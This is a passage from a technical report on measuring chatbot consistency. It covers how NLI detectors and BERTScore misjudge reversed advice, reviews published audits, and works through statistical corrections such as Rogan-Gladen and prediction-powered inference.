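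Kabongo and Guigue attribute the disagreement to the size of the texts compared. DeBERTa compared one statement with another, while Llama compared each statement with the whole reference explanation. Kabongo and Guigue also point out that a system can get high precision from DeBERTa by producing a few statements that are common in reviews. NRT fits that description, since its output covered very little of what shoppers had written.

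Word overlap could contribute too. XRec is the only one of the six systems built on a large language model, and if it words its explanations more freely, an overlap shortcut would lower its DeBERTa score. Llama might also score XRec higher because XRec writes its explanations with an earlier Llama model. Nobody has tested either explanation, and without human labels we can't tell which ranking is closer to the truth. The study does show that changing the grader can change which system ranks first.

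### Conditions for the same problem in a decision audit

A shortcut can change the ranking in a decision audit only if the chatbots differ in the surface feature and the detector responds to that feature when it compares their answers.

There is good evidence that chatbots differ in style. Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language*," gave six recent models the same prompts for essays on topics such as climate change. The models' use of contractions ranged from about 1,200 to over 30,000 per million words. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, cite a study of web articles in which GPT-6 Astra used phrases like "rather than", "not just" and "does not" about 12 times as often as people did. Neither result is based on chatbots giving advice, and the second compares a model with people, so it doesn't show how much chatbots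 differ from each other. *Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (2025), an audit of seven chat models on questions of human rights, also cautions that differences in how often they hedge may reflect style and length.

A consistency audit compares a chatbot's answers with each other, so a cue can matter even if the chatbot uses it no more often than its rivals. For example, a word like "never" is a cue for contradiction when it appears in only one of the two texts. If a chatbot uses such a word in a share $p$ of its answers, independently each time, the share of pairs with the word in only one answer is $2p(1-p)$. That is 50% for a chatbot that uses the word in half its answers and 18% for one that uses it in nine out of ten, so the second chatbot would look more consistent on this cue. However, negation in the hypothesis has a separate effect that grows as the word becomes more frequent, so the two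 effects could partly cancel out.

Copied text also has an equivalent in audits. Suppose one chatbot always answers from the same template but sometimes changes "repair" to "replace", while another always recommends repair but explains it differently each time. A detector that relies on word overlap would miss the first chatbot's reversals and the second's agreement, so it would wrongly rank the first as more consistent. A stock closing line could have a similar effect in a method that averages over sentences, because the line in one answer would be fully supported by the same line in the next.

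Evidence that detectors respond to these cues comes from MNLI sentences, summaries and replies based on a source. No study has measured both conditions on the same set of chatbot decisions, so the claim that shortcuts change the rankings in decision audits is still conjecture.

*Revisiting NLI* also provides some evidence against a large effect. An NLI grader's judgments of whether answers were correct correlated with people's judgments almost equally well for all five chatbots tested (0.63 to 0.67). Similar agreement does not guarantee that the grader's errors go in the same direction for each chatbot, but it makes a strong bias against one of them less likely.

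*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses 137,113 head-to-head human votes on the answers of 116 models. Correcting for formatting, such as bold type and lists, changed the ratings of 87 models by a statistically significant amount, though the old and new ratings had a correlation of 0.985. If shortcuts affect decision audits in a similar way, large differences between chatbots would remain, but closely matched ones could change order.

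## What published consistency audits did and found

Only a few published audits appear to have used an NLI model to compare a chatbot's answers with one another, and most of those concern facts rather than decisions. In one audit of decisions, the researchers tried an NLI model, found its scores uninformative and switched to another measure. Results that favour NLI models come mainly from short answers to factual questions.

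### Advice in a simulated military crisis

Shrivastava and colleagues set their audit in a fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. The prompt describes months of rising tension that end with Chinese militia boats crowding American warships and firing on a helicopter. Each chatbot played an adviser to the US president and recommended a response in one short paragraph, followed by its reasons. The team tested five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, and ran the simulation 20 times with each. Each run produced 190 pairs of answers, for a total of 3,800 pairs per model.

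The auditors' first measure, bidirectional entailment clustering with an MNLI-trained classifier, gave uniformly high inconsistency scores, so they loosened the rule. They now counted two answers as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This helps when one answer repeats the other and adds a detail, but not when each contains something the other lacks. For example, if one recommends talks and a hotline, and the other recommends talks and a naval escort, neither entails the other. Most pairs were neutral in this way, so the looser rule made little difference.

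If the team had counted only contradictions as inconsistent, all the neutral pairs would have passed, and every model would have looked fairly consistent. When most pairs are neutral, an audit's result depends mainly on how the auditor treats them.

### A similarity score in place of three labels

The team settled on BERTScore, which measures how closely the words of two texts match. An encoder turns each token of a text into a list of numbers that also reflects the words around it. For each token in text $x$, the method finds the most similar token in text $y$ and averages these similarities, then does the same in the other direction:

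$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_i \max_j \cos(x_i, y_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_j \max_i \cos(x_i, y_j), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Shrivastava and colleagues used a version of $F$ that runs from about 0 to 1 and subtracted it from 1 to get an inconsistency score. Identical texts score 0, while the pair "I like apples" and "she dislikes driving" scores 1.

The team dropped the NLI labels but still used MNLI indirectly, because the encoder was a large DeBERTa model that had also trained on it. BERTScore encodes each text separately and never produces a label, so a word like "not" can't trigger a "contradiction" label as it can with a cross-encoder. MNLI's cues may still affect the encoder's word embeddings, but nobody seems to have tested this.

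To work out what a given score means, Shrivastava and colleagues had GPT-4o mini answer the questions in TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The same model then edited its answers, and the team scored each original against the edited version. The averages for three kinds of edit were:

- 0.08 for replacing words with synonyms
- 0.17 for reordering clauses or sentences
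- 0.37 for changing the meaning while keeping the sentence structure

They took any score of 0.25 or more to indicate at least some difference in meaning. They read the edits to check them and found that most were correct. In a fourth test, they added an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the potassium in bananas. This raised the score more for short answers than for long ones, so added detail counts as inconsistency here too.

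This calibration leaves out the comparison that matters most in an audit, between two separately sampled answers that give the same advice. The synonym edits kept most of the original words, and the reordering edits were supposed to keep all of them. Two separately sampled answers will usually share far fewer words, whatever they recommend.

The edits that changed the meaning aren't a good model of a decision reversal either. Some reversed a claim, for example by saying that Americans work fewer hours than they used to, not more. But others changed the subject, turning a sentence about George Washington Carver and peanut butter into one about Milton Hershey and chocolate. A reversal can be a much smaller edit. Changing "repair" to "replace" alters one word, while the synonym edits altered at least two words per sentence and averaged only 0.08. A one-word reversal in a long answer could therefore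 score well below 0.25.

Shrivastava and colleagues published several pairs of answers with their scores. The table shows four of these pairs, with the answers shortened. The last column is this report's interpretation of the full answers, not a label from the study.

| Score | First answer | Second answer | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Express regret, propose talks, keep forces in place | The same three steps, with orders not to engage unless directly threatened | Hardly |
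| 0.39 | De-escalate through direct contact, protect personnel | De-escalate through diplomatic channels, ask for a ceasefire, protect personnel | No |
| 0.72 | Send more ships to ensure overwhelming force | Move the task force further from the conflict zone | Yes |
| 0.73 | Talks through the UN, withdraw the damaged destroyer, continue military aid | A UN Security Council session, a hotline, 200 million dollars for automated defences | No |

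The second pair gives nearly the same advice but scores higher than the average for edits that changed the meaning. The last two pairs score almost the same, though a president could follow both answers in the last pair but would struggle to follow both in the third. BERTScore responds to how much two answers differ in wording and content, but it does not distinguish different advice from incompatible advice.

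Shrivastava and colleagues report as their main result that no two answers to the same prompt were semantically consistent at a temperature of 1.0. By their threshold, even the example pair that scored 0.25 is inconsistent. The third pair shows that real reversals occur, and the team also read answers and found that many recommendations had little in common. But without human labels for the pairs, we can't tell from the scores how often a model reversed its advice.

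### When the format changes the order of the models

In free text, GPT-4 was the least consistent of the five models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. Shrivastava and colleagues also had the models rank 19 fixed options, from a high-level visit to Taiwan to a full nuclear attack. They compared rankings with a rescaled version of Kendall's tau, which gives the share of option pairs that two rankings put in a different order. Nineteen options make 171 pairs, so two rankings that order 17 of them differently score about 0.10. On this test, GPT-4 was among the most consistent models, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was the least consistent.

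GPT-4 may have had stable priorities but expressed them in more varied ways than the other models did, in which case the free-text score understated its consistency. But the ranking task may also hide differences, because any sensible adviser would rank nuclear attack near the bottom, and agreement on extreme options can mask disagreement about realistic ones. The study's results don't establish which explanation is right, but they show that the same model can score near the top or at the bottom for consistency depending on the answer format.

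Answer format also mattered in psychiatry. In *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 183 clinician-written questions about diagnosis, treatment and other clinical decisions. Models that did well on multiple choice could still give free-text answers that differed considerably from the option the experts preferred. On the questions about triage and record-keeping, which were deliberately ambiguous, clinicians often disagreed about which options were valid. A chatbot that changes its recommendation on such a question may be giving acceptable advice both times.

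When Shrivastava and colleagues continued the military simulation with a fatal shooting, the answers became more alike. They suggest that a specific incident leaves fewer sensible options. But wording may also explain part of this result, because the new prompt contained one fixed earlier answer from the same model. Every new answer could have borrowed phrases from it, which would also raise BERTScore.

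According to the study's abstract, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can cause more inconsistency than random sampling does. In the detailed results, however, rewording at a temperature of zero caused only about as much inconsistency as repeating the same prompt at a temperature of 0.2, and less than that for GPT-4. For most models, prompt changes had an effect comparable to a temperature of 0.6 or 0.8 only when the team changed the crisis, the chatbot's role or the country it advised. Such changes could reasonably lead to different advice.

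### Short answers to reworded questions

Entailment scores did much better in a series of studies on short factual answers. Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022), in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, used language models to generate 8,956 paraphrases of the TruthfulQA questions. They kept at most six per question and then removed poor ones by hand, which left 3,962. They put these to GPT-3 and to four sizes of OPT, an older family of open models from Meta, and averaged the NLI model's entailment score over all pairs of answers to the same question:

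$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} P_{\text{entailment}}(y_i, y_j)$$

They also averaged the contradiction scores in the same way. To check these measures, three volunteers labelled 903 pairs of answers from the largest OPT model as the same or different in meaning. The volunteers agreed well, with a kappa of 0.84 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023) repeated the exercise in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, this time with answers from text-davinci-003, a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. These are the rank correlations with the human labels in the two studies:

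| Measure | OPT-2.7B (2022) | text-davinci-003 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment score | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| BERTScore | 0.54 | not tested |
| Paraphrase classifier | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Shared words | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Shared names | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Clusters made by a language model | not tested | 0.83 |

In Raj and colleagues' study, the entailment score clearly beat BERTScore, whereas Shrivastava and colleagues found BERTScore more useful for long advice. Raj and colleagues point out that two answers can be similar and still be inconsistent. BERTScore also varied little between models in their study. Shrivastava and colleagues rescaled BERTScore, which spreads out its values and may be one reason they could use it to tell models apart.

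A correlation of 0.70 is also better than it looks, because the volunteers gave yes-or-no labels, which limit how high a rank correlation can go. Suppose half of all pairs are equivalent, no two pairs have the same score, and the correlation is calculated pair by pair. Even a detector that ranks every equivalent pair above every non-equivalent pair would then reach only 0.87.

Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025) again report a correlation of 0.73 in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*. The paper uses the same model as the 2023 study and gives the same figures for the paraphrase classifier, for shared words and for agreement between volunteers. Both papers' numbers therefore most likely come from one set of labels, so the 2025 result is probably not a replication.

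The method with the highest figure in the table, 0.83, doesn't use an NLI model. The team used the language model Flan-T5-XL to decide which answers were equivalent, then calculated the entropy of the clusters. But the method also shortened each answer to a few words before comparing them, and the shortening may account for some of the advantage.

### Why the contradiction score did worse

In the 2022 study, the contradiction score correlated weakly with the human labels (−0.28). The correlation was negative, as expected, because contradictory answers don't mean the same thing. The weak correlation alone doesn't show that the NLI model was bad at finding contradictions, because the volunteers judged equivalence, and many answers that aren't equivalent don't contradict each other.

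An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that of 100 pairs, 40 are equivalent, 50 are different but compatible, and 10 are contradictory. A perfect detector flags exactly the last 10. Its correlation with the equivalence labels is

$$\frac{0 - 0.4 \times 0.1}{\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6}\,\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9}} \approx -0.27$$

which is almost the figure that Raj and colleagues found. So their study supports the entailment score on short answers, but it neither supports nor undermines an audit that counts contradictions.

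The choice between the two scores can change which model looks best. These are the results from the same NLI model when each chatbot always chose its most likely next word:

| Model | Entailment score (higher is better) | Contradiction score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 26.1% | 25.7% |
| OPT-350M | 18.0% | 23.1% |
| OPT-1.3B | 23.6% | 29.4% |
| OPT-2.7B | 27.4% | 28.6% |
| GPT-3 (100 questions only) | 42.5% | 11.3% |

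GPT-3 is well ahead on both the entailment and contradiction scores. Among the OPT models, OPT-350M is the least consistent by entailment but the most consistent by contradiction. It may have given unrelated answers more often, which an NLI model would label neutral.

It is also unclear which NLI model produced these numbers. The main text of both the 2022 and the 2023 study names the largest version of DeBERTa v2, but the appendix of each names a much smaller base version. Both models were trained on MNLI, but they may well make different errors, so anyone who wants to repeat the audit has to guess which one to use.

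### Higher scores after shorter answers

Raj and colleagues (2025) tested Chain of Guidance, a technique for making models more consistent, and their results also show how the format of an answer affects the score. The technique first collects a model's answers to several paraphrases of a question and shortens them to a word or two. It then gives the model these short answers as multiple-choice options and asks it to pick the most correct one for each paraphrase.

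GPT-4's entailment score rose from 48.2% to 90.0% when it chose from a handful of ready-made phrases. A model that keeps picking the same option has become more consistent, but its answers are also easier for an NLI model to grade because they are copies of the same phrase. The score includes both effects, and the study doesn't separate them.

A smaller test with human labels gives some reason for caution about gains in entailment scores. Raj and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on question-and-answer pairs from Chain of Guidance, and its entailment score rose from 21.8% to 26.5%. People judged both answers correct in 32.6% of pairs before this training and 34.7% after it. That gain was less than half as large, though the two measures needn't rise together because the human figure doesn't count pairs that agree on a wrong answer. Ordinary training without Chain of Guidance raised the entailment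 score slightly, to 23.2%, and left the human figure almost unchanged at 32.5%.

An entailment score can also rise because a chatbot repeats itself. Lei and colleagues, who introduced the D-SMART score, report that with their memory system, 38.7% of one open model's turns followed from the earlier dialogue, up from 26.2%. Some of that gain could come from the model restating earlier turns more often.

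On ELI5, a set of questions that call for long explanations, Llama 3 8B had an entailment score of 8.4%, compared with 21.6% on TruthfulQA. Training with Chain of Guidance raised the ELI5 score only to 13–14%. In one example from Raj and colleagues, a trained model explained why American football teams start with two runs up the middle. Its answer meant essentially the same as the reference, but it was much longer and scored low. When they used GPT-4 as a judge instead, it also missed many equivalent answers. They conclude that the field needs measures that work across different answer lengths. These results fit with the neutral labels that Shrivastava and colleagues got on military advice, and suggest that the correlations of 0.70 and 0.73 don't hold for answers of several paragraphs.

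### A contradiction rate of 32.8% that nobody checked

A high contradiction rate can look alarming even when nobody has confirmed that the contradictions are real. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Historical Health Crisis Knowledge in Resource-Limited Settings* (Hasan, 2026) tested GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Llama 3 and Mistral-7B on 100 questions about COVID-19, dengue, Nipah virus and chikungunya in Bangladesh. The same four models had written the questions from passages in official reports and journal articles. BART-large-MNLI, an NLI model from Facebook, compared each of the 400 answers with the passage its question was based on. It labelled 131 answers as contradictions (32.8%), 246 as neutral and 23 as entailed.

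These contradictions are between an answer and a source, so the rate doesn't measure how often a chatbot contradicts itself. Hasan compared the chatbots with each other using embedding similarity, not the NLI model. The rate may not be a good measure of factual errors either, because Hasan reports no human check of the labels and no comparison with unrelated passages. That comparison matters because a different NLI model in *RECOM* flagged 23.9% of randomly matched answers as contradictions, while Llama 3 and Mistral-7B each had a rate of 25% in Hasan's study. The two studies used different texts, so subtracting one rate from the other isn't valid, but some of Hasan's contradictions could be false alarms of the same kind.

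The rest of the analysis can't make up for the missing check. Hasan combined the NLI labels with two other measures into an overall score and reports a correlation of 0.91 between the labels and that score. A high correlation is expected, because the labels make up half of the score. Hasan also reports almost no correlation between the NLI contradictions and hallucination scores from LLM judges. But the judges' scores were synthetic, because a data file was missing when the analysis ran, so this result doesn't show whether real judges would agree with the NLI model.

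The labels still affected the conclusions. GPT-4, with no entailed answers and a contradiction rate of 38%, ranked third overall, behind the much smaller Mistral-7B. Gemini Pro had the most entailed answers (22%) and the most contradictions (43%), and ranked last. A person could have read all 131 flagged answers in a day or two and found out how many were wrong.

An audit of political stance could use an NLI model in a similar way, by comparing each answer with a fixed statement such as "The government should not raise taxes." Because the hypothesis is always the same, a cue in it like "not" pushes every answer's score in the same direction. The cue is therefore less likely to create a false difference between two answers to the same question than if the answers were compared with each other. It could still distort a comparison between results for that statement and results for its opposite,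 "The government should raise taxes." A chatbot that supports a tax rise both times might appear to hold a stronger view in one case.

### The missing measurement

No published study appears to measure what share of an audit's contradiction rate comes from annotation artifacts, and the share can't be worked out from existing figures. Shrivastava and colleagues published no contradiction rate, and Hasan published one without human labels. Kim and colleagues read some of the inconsistent pairs in their audit of security advice, but they sorted them by how the answers differed, not by whether the wording had caused an error in the NLI model's output.

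The studies by Raj and colleagues come closest, because they have both NLI scores and human labels for the same model's answers. But a correlation with human labels combines every source of error. It would fall in the same way whether a pair got the wrong score because one answer was longer or added a detail, because the volunteers made a mistake, or because of a single word like "nothing".

Negation words could matter a great deal on TruthfulQA, because the right answer to many of its questions is a denial. In their 2023 study, Raj and colleagues include this sample answer to a question about what happens if you eat watermelon seeds: "Nothing; they are safe to eat." Another correct answer might say that the seeds pass through the body. The two answers agree, but "nothing" is a typical contradiction cue in SNLI. Raj and colleagues report an average contradiction score of 20.9% for text-davinci-003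 on reworded questions, but they did not test how much of it came from real disagreement and how much from denials like this one.

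## How detector errors turn into audit errors

How much a detector's mistakes distort an audit depends on how common reversals are and on the detector's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of true reversals it flags, and specificity is the share of consistent pairs it leaves unflagged. Both are unknown for long chatbot advice, so the numbers in the worked examples are invented.

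### From error rates to the reported rate

A detector flags some pairs because they are real reversals and others by mistake. If $\pi$ is the true share of reversals, the share of pairs it flags is

$$p = \text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \pi)$$

Suppose two chatbots each reverse their decision in 5% of pairs, and the detector's sensitivity is 0.80 for both. One chatbot writes plainly, and the detector's specificity on its answers is 0.95. The other uses many negations, which the detector sometimes mistakes for contradictions, so specificity is only 0.80. This effect of style is an assumption, though surface features do sway graders in related tasks. With 2,000 pairs from each chatbot, the audit would look like this:

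| | Plain chatbot | Negating chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed pairs | 100 | 100 |
| Reversed pairs flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Consistent pairs flagged by mistake | 95 | 380 |
| Reported reversal rate | 8.75% | 23% |
| Share of flags that are real | 46% | 17% |

The negating chatbot appears to reverse itself more than twice as often, though the true rates are equal. A detector that caught every reversal would add one point to both rates and leave the gap unchanged. False alarms matter more than missed reversals because there are 19 consistent pairs for every reversed one. Even if neither chatbot ever reversed a decision, the audit would report reversal rates of 5% and 20%.

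The reported rate can also be too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the true reversal rate at which missed cases and false alarms cancel out as (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity). This is 20% for the plain chatbot and 50% for the negating one. The audit overstates the rate below that point and understates it above.

A good overall score for the detector doesn't rule out a false gap. In the example, the detector labels 87% of the 4,000 pairs correctly. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) reports a similar problem in real data. Six models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists, and an automatic scorer checked how often they made unsupported claims after different follow-up prompts. On a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer had an F1 of 0.916, but its false-alarm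 rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt.

On a larger matched sample, a prompt expressing certainty produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral one, according to the scorer. With the reference labels, the difference was 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. Those labels came from another language model rather than from people, so the study shows a disagreement between two automatic graders.

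Specificity also depends on what the consistent pairs are like. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested a conflict judge on fact-checking pairs. The judge wrongly flagged 11.3% of pairs in which the evidence supported the claim and 30.7% of pairs in which the evidence was inconclusive. Suppose 80% of one chatbot's consistent pairs repeat the same advice and 20% add something new. With these false-alarm rates, specificity would be about 0.85. For a chatbot with the opposite mix, it would be about 0.73. A chatbot that varies its details could therefore look less consistent even if it used "not" no more often.

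### Working back to the true rate

Solving the formula for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen proposed for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978):

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Statisticians call the denominator Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags reversed and consistent pairs equally often. If the detector's error rates are the same for every chatbot, the difference between two chatbots' reported rates is J times the true difference. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends J over accuracy or F1 for choosing a judge to compare models.

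Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, illustrate the correction with a rapid HIV test. Of 225 pregnant participants, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. With a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969, the corrected rate is 2.4%. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, mostly because specificity was estimated from only 32 people.

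Applied to the two chatbots with their own error rates, the correction gives the right answer for both:

- Plain chatbot: (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0375 / 0.75 = 5%
- Negating chatbot: (0.23 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.60 = 5%

An auditor who uses the average specificity of 0.875 for both chatbots gets estimates of −5.6% for the plain one and 15.6% for the negating one. Raising the negative estimate to zero leaves a false gap of 15.6 points, slightly larger than the uncorrected gap of 14.25. If the auditor instead measured the error rates only on the plain chatbot and applied them to both, the estimate for the negating chatbot would be 24%.

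Correcting both estimates with the same error rates can't remove a false gap. The specificity in the numerator cancels out when one estimate is subtracted from the other, leaving the reported gap divided by J. Since J is less than 1 for any imperfect detector that does better than chance, the correction makes the gap larger. The negative estimate is at least a useful warning, and setting it to zero hides that warning. Edwards and colleagues explain that an impossible estimate means no true rate could have produced the observed one with those error rates.

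Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case in which sharing error rates made a real comparison much worse. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and an LLM judge assessed their reasoning. These were the estimates of Gemma's lead with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
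|---|---|---|
| Known answers | 4.8 | |
| Judge, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |

Correcting each model separately removed the confident mistake but left an interval too wide to be useful. The judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives one reason why error rates may differ, which is that LLM judges overrate models weaker than themselves because they accept wrong answers they would have given themselves.

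### Comparing every sentence with every other

False alarms accumulate when an auditor compares every sentence of one answer with every sentence of the other and counts a single flag as a contradiction. With ten sentences in each answer and an independent 1% chance of error per pair, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of consistent sentence pairs, and an audit calls two answers inconsistent if any pair of sentences between them is flagged. Two ten-sentence answers have 100 such pairs, so if the errors are independent, specificity falls from 0.99 for sentence pairs to 0.37 for whole answers. The audit would then have a 63% chance of wrongly flagging two consistent answers. That chance is 22% with five sentences per answer and 98% with twenty. To keep it at 5% for ten-sentence answers, the detector could wrongly flag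 only about one sentence pair in 2,000.

*Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* (2022) also compares every pair of passages, but uses the scores to rank passages by how likely they are to conflict. A false alarm does less harm in a ranking than under a rule that rejects the whole answer.

When errors are dependent, the average number of false alarms is still one per 100 pairs, but their distribution changes. Suppose an error depends only on the hypothesis, for example on whether it contains "never". Each of the ten hypotheses then causes either ten false alarms or none, and the chance of at least one false alarm falls from 63% to about 10%.

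Dependence also makes the audit's total less predictable. With ten answers to a question, each answer is in nine of the 45 pairs, so one misleading sentence could add 20 percentage points to that question's contradiction rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem when applying the Rogan-Gladen correction to 65,704 pairs of items from different peer reviewers. It calculates the uncertainty by resampling whole scientific papers instead of single pairs. An auditor could likewise resample whole questions.

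An error rate of 1% may be optimistic, because most sentence pairs from two answers are about different things. In *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) paired factual claims with Wikipedia sentences that were mostly irrelevant to them. When a model trained on SNLI labelled a pair a contradiction, it was right only 8.4% of the time, and a model trained on MNLI was right 10.9% of the time. Another NLI model had already selected these pairs as apparent entailments or contradictions, so the figures aren't ordinary error rates, but they are consistent with the high contradiction rate for randomly matched answers in *RECOM*.

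Reading longer passages doesn't fully solve the problem either. The judge in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* detected a contradiction among five consistent claims almost as often as it detected one on its own (84.3% against 85.3%). But the share of its flags that were correct fell from 92.1% to 81.9%, because it flagged more of the consistent passages.

### Detectors that call almost everything neutral

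A detector that misses most reversals hides real differences between chatbots. Suppose one chatbot reverses 5% of its decisions and another reverses 30%, and the detector flags only 10% of reversals and 1% of consistent pairs. The measured contradiction rates would be about 1.5% and 3.7%, so both chatbots would look consistent.

Clustering treats neutral pairs as different, so it would make the same two chatbots look very inconsistent. If the detector recognises mutual entailment in 10% of the pairs that agree and never in a reversed pair, it puts the two answers in different clusters for 90.5% of one chatbot's pairs and 93% of the other's. In both audits, a true gap of 25 points shrinks to less than three. The uniformly high scores in the wargame study may partly reflect this kind of failure.

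If a detector flags nothing, no formula can recover the true defect rate from its output. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of LLM judges that monitor chatbots handling transactions, describes a batch in which the judge reported no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23. When the reported rate is zero, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives zero or a negative number, whatever the true rate is.

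### A few human labels and many automatic ones

An auditor with some human labels can correct the result without estimating sensitivity and specificity. Prediction-powered inference, a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), measures the detector's average error on a small labelled sample and subtracts it from the result on a large unlabelled one:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(f_j - y_j)$$

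Here $f$ is 1 if the detector flags a pair, and $y$ is 1 if people judge it a reversal. The detector alone scores $N$ pairs, and both the detector and people judge a separate set of $n$ pairs.

Suppose the detector flags 23% of 10,000 pairs from the negating chatbot as reversals. People then label 200 more pairs, drawn at random, and find 10 reversals, while the detector flags 46 of the same 200. The detector has overcounted by 36 pairs in 200, or 18 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of the reversal rate is 23 − 18 = 5%. The correction is the same whether negation, length or something else caused the errors.

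The estimate may still be imprecise. *PPI++* (2023) refines the method by giving the detector less weight when its output predicts the human labels less well. The table shows approximate 95% margins of error for the two chatbots, calculated from the standard formulas with 200 labels and 10,000 automatic scores per chatbot. The calculation treats pairs as independent, and the margins are rough because each labelled sample contains only about ten reversals.

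| Method | Plain chatbot | Negating chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±3.0 points | ±3.0 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, own error rates | ±4.3 points | ±9.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.3 points | ±5.7 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.5 points | ±2.9 points |

When reversals are rare and the detector is noisy, two of the three corrections are less precise than using the human labels alone. The third, PPI++, is more precise, but only barely for the negating chatbot. Reaching ±1 point with human labels alone would take about 1,800 labels per chatbot.

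*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the fraction of labelling a detector saves equals the squared correlation between its output and the human labels. By this rule, the detector saves about 33% of the labelling for the plain chatbot and 10% for the negating one.

In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) derive a similar rule for comparing two systems on the same inputs, and test their method on machine translation. The number of human labels saved depends on how well the difference between the two systems' automatic scores correlates with the difference between their human scores. A detector with a constant bias against one chatbot could therefore still save labels, provided its score differences follow the human ones from question to question.

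Recent tests on LLM judges gave similar results. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using human votes on 10% of the comparisons and an LLM judge on the rest. The judges' sensitivity and specificity summed to between 1.14 and 1.46. PPI++ gave 90% intervals with average widths of 0.27–0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.76–0.96 for the Rogan-Gladen correction. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

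Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction, because it still works when the labelled sample has a different share of positives from the full audit. Suppose people label a set of pairs from the negating chatbot, and half of those pairs are reversals. The detector's misses and false alarms then cancel out in that set, so prediction-powered inference subtracts nothing and leaves the estimate at 23%. Rogan-Gladen still gives 5%. But Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on human votes between chatbots, and none was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than human labels alone.

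*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates the true rate and the judge's error rates together, while keeping the error rates within set limits.

### When the correction fails

Error rates measured on one kind of text may be badly wrong for another. An auditor with no labelled advice might borrow the sensitivity of 0.74 and specificity of about 0.90 that Nie and colleagues' best detector achieved on casual chat. With these figures, the auditor's estimate would be negative for the plain illustrative chatbot and about 20% for the negating one, when both should be 5%.

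Prediction-powered inference has the same weakness if the labelled pairs come from another chatbot or another kind of question, because it then subtracts the wrong average error. Drawing a suitable sample is part of designing the audit.

Even with correct sampling, the corrected rate can be far off when sensitivity plus specificity is close to 1. The correction divides by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a small J magnifies every error. For the plain chatbot, J is 0.75, and overestimating specificity by one point changes the corrected rate from 5% to about 6%. The detector that calls almost everything neutral has a J of 0.09. For a chatbot with a true rate of 5%, overestimating that detector's specificity by one point gives a corrected rate of 14.5%, and underestimating it by one point gives −7%.

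Crayton found the same kind of imprecision even with a scorer that had far lower error rates. Correcting one comparison between prompts changed the estimated difference from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. The scorer had missed no unsupported claims under either prompt, and its specificity was 0.96 for one and 0.82 for the other, but those figures came from only 48 responses per prompt.

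## Checks that would expose a faulty audit

Only human labels can show how often a detector is wrong about a particular chatbot's answers. But many faults show up in checks that need only computing time or careful writing, so it makes sense to run those first and pay for labels only if the detector passes. The quickest check is to count the answer pairs that exceed the detector's input limit. Truncating these pairs can remove the decision from both answers.

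### Checks that need no labels

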